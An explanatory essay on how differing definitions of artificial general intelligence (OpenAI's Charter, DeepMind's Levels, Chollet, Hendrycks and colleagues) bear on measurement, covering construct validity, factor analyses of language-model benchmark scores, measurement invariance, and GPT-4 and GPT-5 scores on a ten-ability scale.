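# How vague definitions of general intelligence distort AI forecasts, policy thresholds and claims of success

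## What AGI has been taken to mean, and how a definition can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for AI with broad ability at roughly the human level, in contrast to programs that do one job, such as playing chess. AI companies name it as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and lawyers and legislators have written rules that depend on it or on something close to it. These groups have never agreed on what the term means. Their definitions overlap but have different criteria, so a system can be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

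OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is such a system. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind published a scale with several grades of AGI and put ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI ran on GPT-4 and its predecessor, in the lowest, "Emerging AGI". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they did so because it matched or somewhat outperformed an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent on a scale where only 100 per cent counts as AGI.

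"Emerging" is a weak pass, since the DeepMind researchers kept the usual sense of AGI for the next grade up, "Competent", which no public system had then reached. But definitions give different verdicts even without that grade. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several definitions to a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that AI was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many separate cognitive tasks. The claim could pass if AGI means good results on a chosen set of tasks. It failed if AGI means matching the adult across the whole range of mental abilities, or learning unfamiliar skills efficiently. People could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about whether AI was AGI. These verdicts apply only to the systems of 2024 and 2025, but the disagreement began well before the September 2026 announcements that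 AGI had arrived.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that "advanced artificial general intelligence" and other new technologies could set off an arms race. The phrase meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Their ability to run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle mattered because human fatigue and reluctance had always limited how fast countries could arm. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", so it reads like a general statement about minds instead of a remark about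 factories and armies.

The term caught on after it was coined a second time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was putting together a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for a less controversial name. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence" around 2002. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give the year as 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper. The name appealed partly because psychologists already spoke of general intelligence and of a general factor (g), a statistical dimension that accounts for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The book described systems that had some self-understanding and control over themselves, and could learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made. The term therefore had two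 meanings almost from the start, one about replacing human labour and one about learning.

The term "AGI" also served a purpose within the field. In the late 1990s, programs like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess, made some researchers feel that their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal of building broad, humanlike machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that "AGI" was an attempt to get back to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everyone else. Either way, researchers were using the term to indicate a direction, and a vague term was enough for that. Predicting when AGI will arrive, or writing it into a contract or law, requires a more precise definition.

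### Four definitions

Dozens of definitions now exist. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) samples them, from intelligence comparable to a human's in resourcefulness and reliability to surpassing the smartest humans in all human cognitive skills. Much of the argument concerns four of them. OpenAI put one in its Charter, the statement of principles behind its mission. Google DeepMind's is the graded scale already mentioned, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues called Levels of AGI. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offered a measure of learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues used the educated adult as their standard.

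| Definition | What counts as success | Who provides the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | "Humans", presumably those who do the work |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Reaching a set percentile of human performance over a wide range of tasks | Skilled adults, except in the lowest grade |
| Chollet | Turning limited knowledge and practice into new skills | People, with the knowledge humans are born with |
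| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a person's whole range of cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |

OpenAI's full wording is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and Aguilera Briones adds that the boundaries around occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time are also undefined. A good defence of the definition is that AGI matters to society largely because of what it would do to work, so a definition about work measures what people care about. But it is a poor measure of mind, because a firm may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap, and a machine may have an ability that nobody pays for. OpenAI has also used the term differently, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, to mean "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Our principles*, the company's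 chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

The Levels of AGI classify systems by performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks at which it reaches that standard. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but only at the board game Go.

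Replacing a yes-or-no question with grades is an improvement, but Morris and colleagues defined breadth less carefully than depth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a system can only be "narrow" or "general" on this scale, and propose five degrees of generality instead. Morris and colleagues also did not specify the tasks, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human standard. Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks was "an active area of research".

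In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, a DeepMind group that includes Morris, gave part of an answer by publishing a plan for testing ten mental faculties. They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The earlier scale used "skilled adults", so the 50th percentile is a different standard in each document.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the test differs from the practice. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks unknown to them beforehand, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet argues against measuring performance instead, because developers can get a high score on any task they know in advance by building in knowledge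 about it or supplying unlimited training data, and neither requires the system to be intelligent.

The distance between practice and test has an exact definition. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can use t as input. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and T the shortest one that does as well as possible on the practice material. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

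GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

which lies between 0 and 1. If T already does well enough in the test, there is nothing to add and the difficulty is zero. If T is hardly any help, the system has to come up with nearly all of S by itself, and the value is close to 1.

No general procedure exists for calculating H, so people mostly know the definition through ARC-AGI, Chollet's collection of puzzles that are easy for humans and hard to solve from memory. When systems beat the first version by using more computing power, its makers built a harder second one. Aguilera Briones points out that this revision was legitimate and done openly, but that scores on the two versions cannot be directly compared. A stronger objection is that such a test may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, welcomes the definition but doubts that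 "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to learning efficiency.

Chollet argues that general intelligence is a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks, not something a system either has or lacks. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. If general intelligence is a matter of degree, a predicted date for AGI means little until someone has specified the range of tasks and the threshold.

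Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems against their educated adult on ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. They say they mean human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. A system that did most paid work but had a very poor long-term memory could meet OpenAI's definition and not theirs. The reverse could also happen, because a well-educated adult cannot do most specialised jobs and a machine that matched one might not be able to either. Aguilera Briones says that the Levels, Chollet's measure and the educated adult are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one.

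### Measuring something nobody can see

Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence and anxiety long before it arose with AGI, and they developed terms for it. Physical fitness, a comparison Chollet also uses, illustrates them. Fitness is a construct, meaning that people can't observe it directly and instead infer it from what someone can do. A gym that wants to rank its members by fitness needs an operational definition, a statement of which observable results will count, such as the distance a member can run in twelve minutes.

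A gym can measure exactly how far someone runs in twelve minutes, but it needs further evidence to treat that distance as a measure of fitness. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct, which here is fitness. That reading gains support if good runners also swim and lift better than poor ones, and loses support if the score depends mostly on who owns decent shoes. In arguments about AGI, a benchmark score or a list of automated jobs corresponds to the distance run, and general intelligence corresponds to fitness.

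*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the founding paper on the subject, deals with qualities that have no accepted measure. A teacher can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but a test of anxiety has no equivalent check. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations that connects constructs to one another and at least some of them to things people can observe.

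In their imaginary example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results fit anxiety and make ambition unlikely, which no single result could have shown.

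On this account, anyone who claims that a machine is generally intelligent should give the public a similar web. Freiesleben (2026) explains what that involves for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, using reasoning as the example. Researchers first write down which tasks make up reasoning, which other abilities should rise and fall with it (such as working memory) and which should not. They then build a test for each task and check that independent tests of the same task agree. Finally, they check across many models whether the scores move together as expected.

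If models that reason very well turn out to have almost no working memory, then the test is bad, the theory does not fit machines, or both, and there is no simple way to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first. For general intelligence, the web of expected relationships would have to be much larger. For example, we would expect a high-scoring system to learn an unfamiliar job faster than a low-scoring one, and to cope when someone changes the format of a question.

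This standard is demanding, and psychologists themselves often do not meet it. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows the construct validity of many popular measures.

Cronbach and Meehl allow a concept to start out imprecise, so not every vague definition of AGI deserves blame. The notion of temperature began with the fact that some things feel hotter than others. Columns of mercury roughly agreed with those feelings and behaved more regularly. Eventually a theory of molecular motion explained why, and by then the sense of touch, the original standard, hardly mattered. Cronbach and Meehl also admit that psychologists will not know precisely what anxiety is until they know all the laws about it. But they rule out public validation among people who mean different things by the same term. If one person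 takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second person that a test works will persuade the first that it does not.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to what people conclude from it. On their account, establishing validity means arguing from a score to an interpretation and a use, with evidence and assumptions supporting each step. Anyone who calls a machine generally intelligent would have to say what is supposed to follow. The argument has to connect the score with what the parties were bargaining over if the label ends a company's obligations under a contract, or with danger if the label triggers a safety duty. The same score might be good enough for one purpose and useless for the other.

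Aguilera Briones similarly sorts definitions by purpose. A public ruling on whether AGI has arrived needs a precise definition, colleagues who only want a common vocabulary can use a vaguer one, and a trigger for early precautions should tolerate some false alarms. Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane give little help in defining the construct, and that they admit so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it becomes hard to tell when anyone has established validity.

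In 2004, Denny Borsboom argued for a stricter, causal account, on which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes mercury expand. For a test of AGI to meet it, researchers would have to find a feature of the machine that amounts to general intelligence and show that it causes the results on many kinds of task. Researchers who trace the inner workings of language models have found mechanisms for narrow functions, like addition or references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben judges that evidence too fragmentary to support claims about something as broad as reasoning.

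A strict follower of Borsboom could conclude that there is no such attribute as artificial general intelligence to measure. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea for people too, telling Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If she is right, no test of general intelligence can be valid on Borsboom's causal account. Her objection is much weaker against Cronbach and Meehl's account, where a construct can be justified by how it organises what people observe.

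Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models because it gives a term like "reasoning" some content without requiring proof that reasoning exists as a thing inside the model, but accepts that the other two accounts can supplement it. This preference seems right for research. In a contract or a law, however, the use comes first, and the consequences are the reason for having a definition. Messick and Kane's question is more pressing there, and Freiesleben accepts that their ideas will be needed if attention turns to the legal and ethical side of test scores.

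### How a definition can miss

A test or definition underrepresents a construct when it omits part of it, as a mathematics test does if it covers only arithmetic and leaves out geometry and algebra. It has irrelevant difficulty when it demands something outside the construct. For example, pupils who know the mathematics may fail because the questions are so wordy that they misread them, which is close to an example in Cronbach and Meehl. Outside influences can also raise a score. If a language model's training data included the test questions, a good result may show little more than memory of the answers.

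Whether something is a fault depends on what the construct is, and people often disagree about that with AGI. Early ideas of AGI included a lot of physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car, and the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to make a pot of coffee in a stranger's house. Robots continued to struggle with objects. Mitchell told Scientific American that physical tasks then disappeared from common definitions, until AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That change removed an irrelevant difficulty if general intelligence is purely mental. But if general intelligence includes managing in the physical world, the change introduced underrepresentation and brought AGI nearer without any advance in the machines.

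The wording of a definition can also cause trouble by being vague or ambiguous. A vague definition has borderline cases. Two people can agree on what "outperform" means and still not know whether a system outperforms accountants if it does better on ordinary tax returns but needs help with unusual ones. A definition is ambiguous when it has several meanings, as "aggressiveness" had for the two testers and "AGI" has had on OpenAI's pages. Each meaning may be precise, but people may not notice for some time that they are discussing different things.

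A bad proxy is a precise measure of the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl mention hunger, which an experimenter might define as the time since an animal last ate. That time is easy to measure, but if hunger means the body's need for food, it leaves out how much energy the animal has used since eating. A cut-off can fix vagueness, though it will be a little arbitrary, and choosing one meaning or using two words can fix ambiguity. Neither remedy fixes a bad proxy, and timing the animal's fast to the minute wouldn't either, because it would still leave out the energy used.

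## Whether test scores reveal a general ability in language models

The idea of a general factor, g, goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman reported positive correlations between mental tests that seemed to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of tests and many populations, and it is the main evidence that people have a general intelligence. Since 2023, researchers have looked for this pattern in language models. If it is there, they might be able to measure AGI, not just debate what the term means.

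### What the general factor is

Psychologists extract g by factor analysis, which looks for a few unseen variables that could account for the correlations between many tests. With one factor, a person's score on test i is

X_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here g is the person's position on the factor, λ_i is the test's loading (how strongly scores on it depend on the factor), and e_i is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. If the scores are on a standard scale and only g connects the tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so an analyst can work out the loadings from the correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor accounts for.

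Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the test scores that varies most from person to person. It does not set aside the variance specific to each test, so it tends to give the first component a larger share of the variance. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this share is typically 40 to 60 per cent in people.

Psychologists mostly accept that scores on different mental tests correlate, but they disagree about the cause. Spearman thought of g, the general factor, as a kind of "mental energy", and Arthur Jensen later connected it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. The evidence for a real general ability is that g from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with g from a quite different set, and that g predicts how people do at school and at work. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that tests would also correlate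 if each one drew on many small, unrelated abilities and different tests shared some of them.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose people have four skills that are completely independent of one another: reading, memory, arithmetic and visualisation. Each of four tests depends equally on three of them. Word problems need everything except visualisation, map questions everything except arithmetic, chart questions everything except memory, and mental geometry everything except reading. The tests then correlate like this:

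| | Word problems | Map questions | Chart questions | Mental geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Map questions | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chart questions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mental geometry | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Any two tests share two of their three skills, so every correlation is two thirds. A single factor fits these correlations perfectly, even though no skill is common to all four tests and how well someone reads doesn't predict how good their memory is. Each test has a loading of 0.82 (the square root of 0.67), and the factor accounts for 67 per cent of the variance, or 75 per cent by principal component analysis.

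The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, also explains why abilities correlate without assuming a single underlying cause. In this model, abilities start out separate but help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more arithmetic from the textbook, and by adulthood they correlate. On both Thomson's account and this one, g is a summary of abilities, much as a share index summarises a market without moving the prices. An index of useful skills would also predict success at work, so the evidence from schools and jobs does not settle whether g is a cause or only a summary.

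### Factor analyses of language models

Ryan Burnell and colleagues were the first to apply factor analysis to language models' test scores, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). In the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, they found three factors, roughly comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The tasks correlated 0.56 with one another on average, but the three factors fitted the data badly, which is unsurprising with so few models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) points out that the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

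In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from a public leaderboard. They first tried factors from a theory of human abilities but could not get an acceptable fit. A general factor behind all 12 tests, plus a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing, did fit the scores. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and the tests had an average loading of 0.81 on it.

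Those figures are almost the same as in the imaginary example, where no general ability exists. A large factor therefore can't rule out Thomson's explanation for language models, though this doesn't show that the explanation is right. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term general "achievement". According to Krakauer, they thought the scores reflected acquired knowledge and found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

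Newer papers report similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70 per cent, though up to three factors were larger than random data would produce.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor |
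|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 (Kearns counts 34) | 33% of shared variance |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
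| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because "shared variance" leaves out whatever is peculiar to each test.

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, and people have no equivalent of a parameter count. An ordinary factor analysis of scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks, gave one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns then revised the analysis so that size could influence the abilities, which in turn influenced the scores. The revision also let scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since a multiple-choice score starts at the level of guessing and can't go above 100 per cent. With both changes, no factor dominated, and the three largest had 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the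 shared variance.

Kearns's results don't quite support the conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When the analysis used the curves but no information about size, the three factors came out at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curves broke up the dominant factor. Subtracting the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but leaves a good deal unexplained. The result is still a problem for claims of a general factor, because whether one factor dominates seems to depend on how the analyst scales the scores.

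Krakauer tested whether progress over time, instead of model size, could explain the general factor. Only 19 models had published scores on all five chosen tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, but the share was still 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the trend over release dates, so progress over time does not fully explain the general factor either.

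Krakauer also argues that the factor has been weakening. On four of the tests, its share was 92 per cent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, so the claim is little more than a guess worth checking.

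Krakauer also argues that the models have specialised abilities beneath the general one, because the correlations left after removing the first component were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But when five tests count about equally towards a component, what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If these remainders also have similar spreads, they will correlate at about −0.25 on average, whether or not the models have specialised abilities.

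Another approach is to check whether tests with different names measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 standard AI tests and analysed 48 of the tests. Knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as they did with one another. The paper also tried to predict which individual questions a model would get right. Allowing for two abilities instead of one improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The improvement was 0.062 for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse too much, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

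Someone who believes in a general factor would expect knowledge and reasoning to be hard to tell apart. That difficulty is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to score abilities separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with ten abilities.

Desai and colleagues also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar results about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some tests also seem to be mislabelled. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

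### Related models and leaked questions

Factor analysis normally treats each person as a separate case, but language models are often closely related. The leaderboard that Kearns used lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. If a dataset contained a hundred nearly identical copies of one strong model and a hundred of one weak model, every pair of tests would correlate almost perfectly. Factor analysis would then produce a very strong general factor from what are really two cases.

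Researchers can reduce this problem. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing near-duplicates, and Desai and colleagues accounted for model families in their margins of error. But models from rival companies also learn from much of the same internet text, and each company designs its new model to beat the last one. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in private testing, which makes it hard to say what wider population the released models represent.

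Leaked test questions can also create correlations between test scores. Suppose one company's training data include the questions from five popular tests, while another company filters them out. The first company's models will do better on all five, and the resulting correlation will partly reflect how carefully each company cleaned its data. Leaks could also weaken correlations if each company trained on a different test, but developers tend to aim at the same well-known tests, so leaks seem more likely to strengthen them.

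Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, say that test questions are likely to leak even when developers act in good faith. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models scored noticeably better than they did on new questions of the same kind.

### Giving human tests to machines

Even a general factor free of all these problems might not be the same as g in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died. Psychologists choose a human test's questions and decide what its scores mean by studying a particular human population, so they need new evidence to use the test on a different population.

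The condition that such evidence has to meet is measurement invariance: the test must measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. In symbols,

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

where ξ is the level of the trait and F is the distribution of scores X. Among individuals with the same level of the trait, scores must not depend on the group they belong to. A vocabulary test full of cricket terms would fail between English and American pupils, because Americans with equally large vocabularies would score lower. Researchers usually fit the factor model to each group and compare the results. A weaker version of the condition requires only the loadings to match.

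Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a personality questionnaire. One item measures open-mindedness by asking people to rate how inventive they are. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in their answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variance. An earlier paper by Sühr and others, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), also found that language models' loadings differed from people's.

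This is good evidence against reading a human personality into GPT-4's answers. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, since describing yourself on a questionnaire differs a lot from taking a test with right answers. The paper also treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, which it acknowledges is disputable.

Their argument about ability tests is more general. MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law raises a model's overall score far more than extra training in chemistry. It would be odd to say that the law training had made the model more intelligent. They also describe an imaginary benchmark whose makers say it measures general intelligence because its scores agree with those of other intelligence benchmarks. If those benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence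 that the new one doesn't either. All of them might be measuring how much computing went into training.

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue for adapting psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to AI because nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task that users will think of. A measure of an ability such as spatial reasoning might predict how a system will do at navigation, at recognising rotated shapes and at jobs that don't exist yet.

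AI testers would borrow methods from human testing more than questions. With item response theory, for example, they can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale. They can then compare models that took different sets of questions, which helps when old questions leak and have to be replaced. With another technique, they can look for individual questions that are unfairly hard for people or for machines, after accounting for overall ability.

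The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues also warn against giving human tests to machines unchanged. For example, quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being smarter. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a more recent proposal for tests designed for AI, would likewise require proof that a test works consistently across models, languages and settings.

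Researchers differ over how far to trust human concepts as a starting point. Wang and colleagues would redefine a concept like emotional intelligence to suit machines, whereas Sühr and colleagues fear that keeping the human word will mislead people. Wang and colleagues also think we could "confidently" predict that a system with excellent communication and clinical reasoning would make a good medical assistant, without testing it on specific tasks. That seems too optimistic, because researchers struggle even to separate reasoning from knowledge.

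Researchers can still compare machines with people. A program that prepares tax returns more accurately than accountants do is better at preparing tax returns, and no theory of intelligence is needed to say so. Measurement invariance matters when someone infers from a score that machines and people share a trait, or expects a machine with a human's score to have the human's other abilities. Definitions of AGI based on human mental abilities usually need that inference, while definitions based on work can partly avoid it by assessing the work directly.

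### The quality of the tests

A factor analysis can only summarise the tests that go into it. Bean and colleagues reviewed how well researchers design these tests. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences for those about language-model benchmarks and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. Then 29 experts went through the remaining 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

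Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Datasets that were easy to get supplied all of the questions in 12.3 per cent of cases and some of them in another 27.0 per cent. Relying on such datasets can subtly distort results. For instance, questions taken from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles awkward ones.

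The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, including some influential ones. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages could be slightly off, but the problems would still be common.

### What a forecaster can do with a general score

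A general score helps predict other test scores. Kearns held back each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used these estimates, with the weaker 80 per cent of results on the missing task, to predict the strongest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's factors, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but both predicted the results much better than size did. So a forecaster can reasonably expect a model that leads on today's tests to do well on the next test of the same kind.

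Predicting AGI this way is much harder. A general factor describes differences between models, not how good any of them are. If every model gained ten points on every test, the correlations would stay the same. A group of weak models can therefore have a stronger general factor than a group of very capable ones. For the same reason, progress towards AGI need not increase the share of variance that a single component accounts for, although Krakauer suggests it should. A fall in that share from 92 to 64 per cent is not evidence that AGI is getting further away.

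The scale also has no point that means "human level". Krakauer's general score puts Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model, at 0 and OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, at 100 only because they came last and first among the 19 models. A forecaster could extend the line and name the month when a model would reach 200, but nobody knows what a model at 200 could do. Tests also stop distinguishing the best models once those models get nearly everything right, and replacing a test breaks the series of scores, as happened with ARC-AGI.

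A forecast about work or daily life needs evidence that connects test scores to performance in those settings. Psychologists know that g predicts job performance because they have compared people's test scores with their performance at work. That finding doesn't carry over to language models, which may do very well in exams and still lose track of a month-long project. Forecasters would have to find out whether models with higher general scores also finish more real work, and what score corresponds to the kind of AGI they have in mind. Most existing tests provide little of this evidence, since fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

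## A score for AGI built from a theory of human abilities

A general score from factor analysis has no point that means "human level". Hendrycks and colleagues instead use a human standard, counting a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They divide these into ten abilities and give a system up to ten points for each, so a system with 100 points is AGI. Unlike most definitions, this one is specific enough for readers to check how much the result depends on the choice of tests, weights and averaging method.

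### Where the ten abilities come from

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as keeping a beat or thinking of words that rhyme. Narrow abilities that tend to go together in people form a broad ability, such as hearing or reasoning, in the middle layer, and g is the top layer. Psychologists identified these layers through factor analyses of many people's test scores. The theory has critics within psychology, but Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, notes that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted it over the past three decades.

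Kevin McGrew, who combined Carroll's model with the earlier work of Cattell and Horn, co-wrote the AGI definition with 32 others. One of McGrew's lists has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. They also merged two kinds of knowledge and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, leaving ten abilities.

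### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Getting top marks in American school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving competition problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
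| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a film just after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Reading a clock face | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
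| Speed | Reacting to a blue flash in a video | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has several smaller tests worth a few points, and many of these are pass or fail. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on part of one of these, where people average 88.9. GPT-4o, released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 43.8. GPT-5 improved a lot on GPT-4o but still got no points for visual reasoning.

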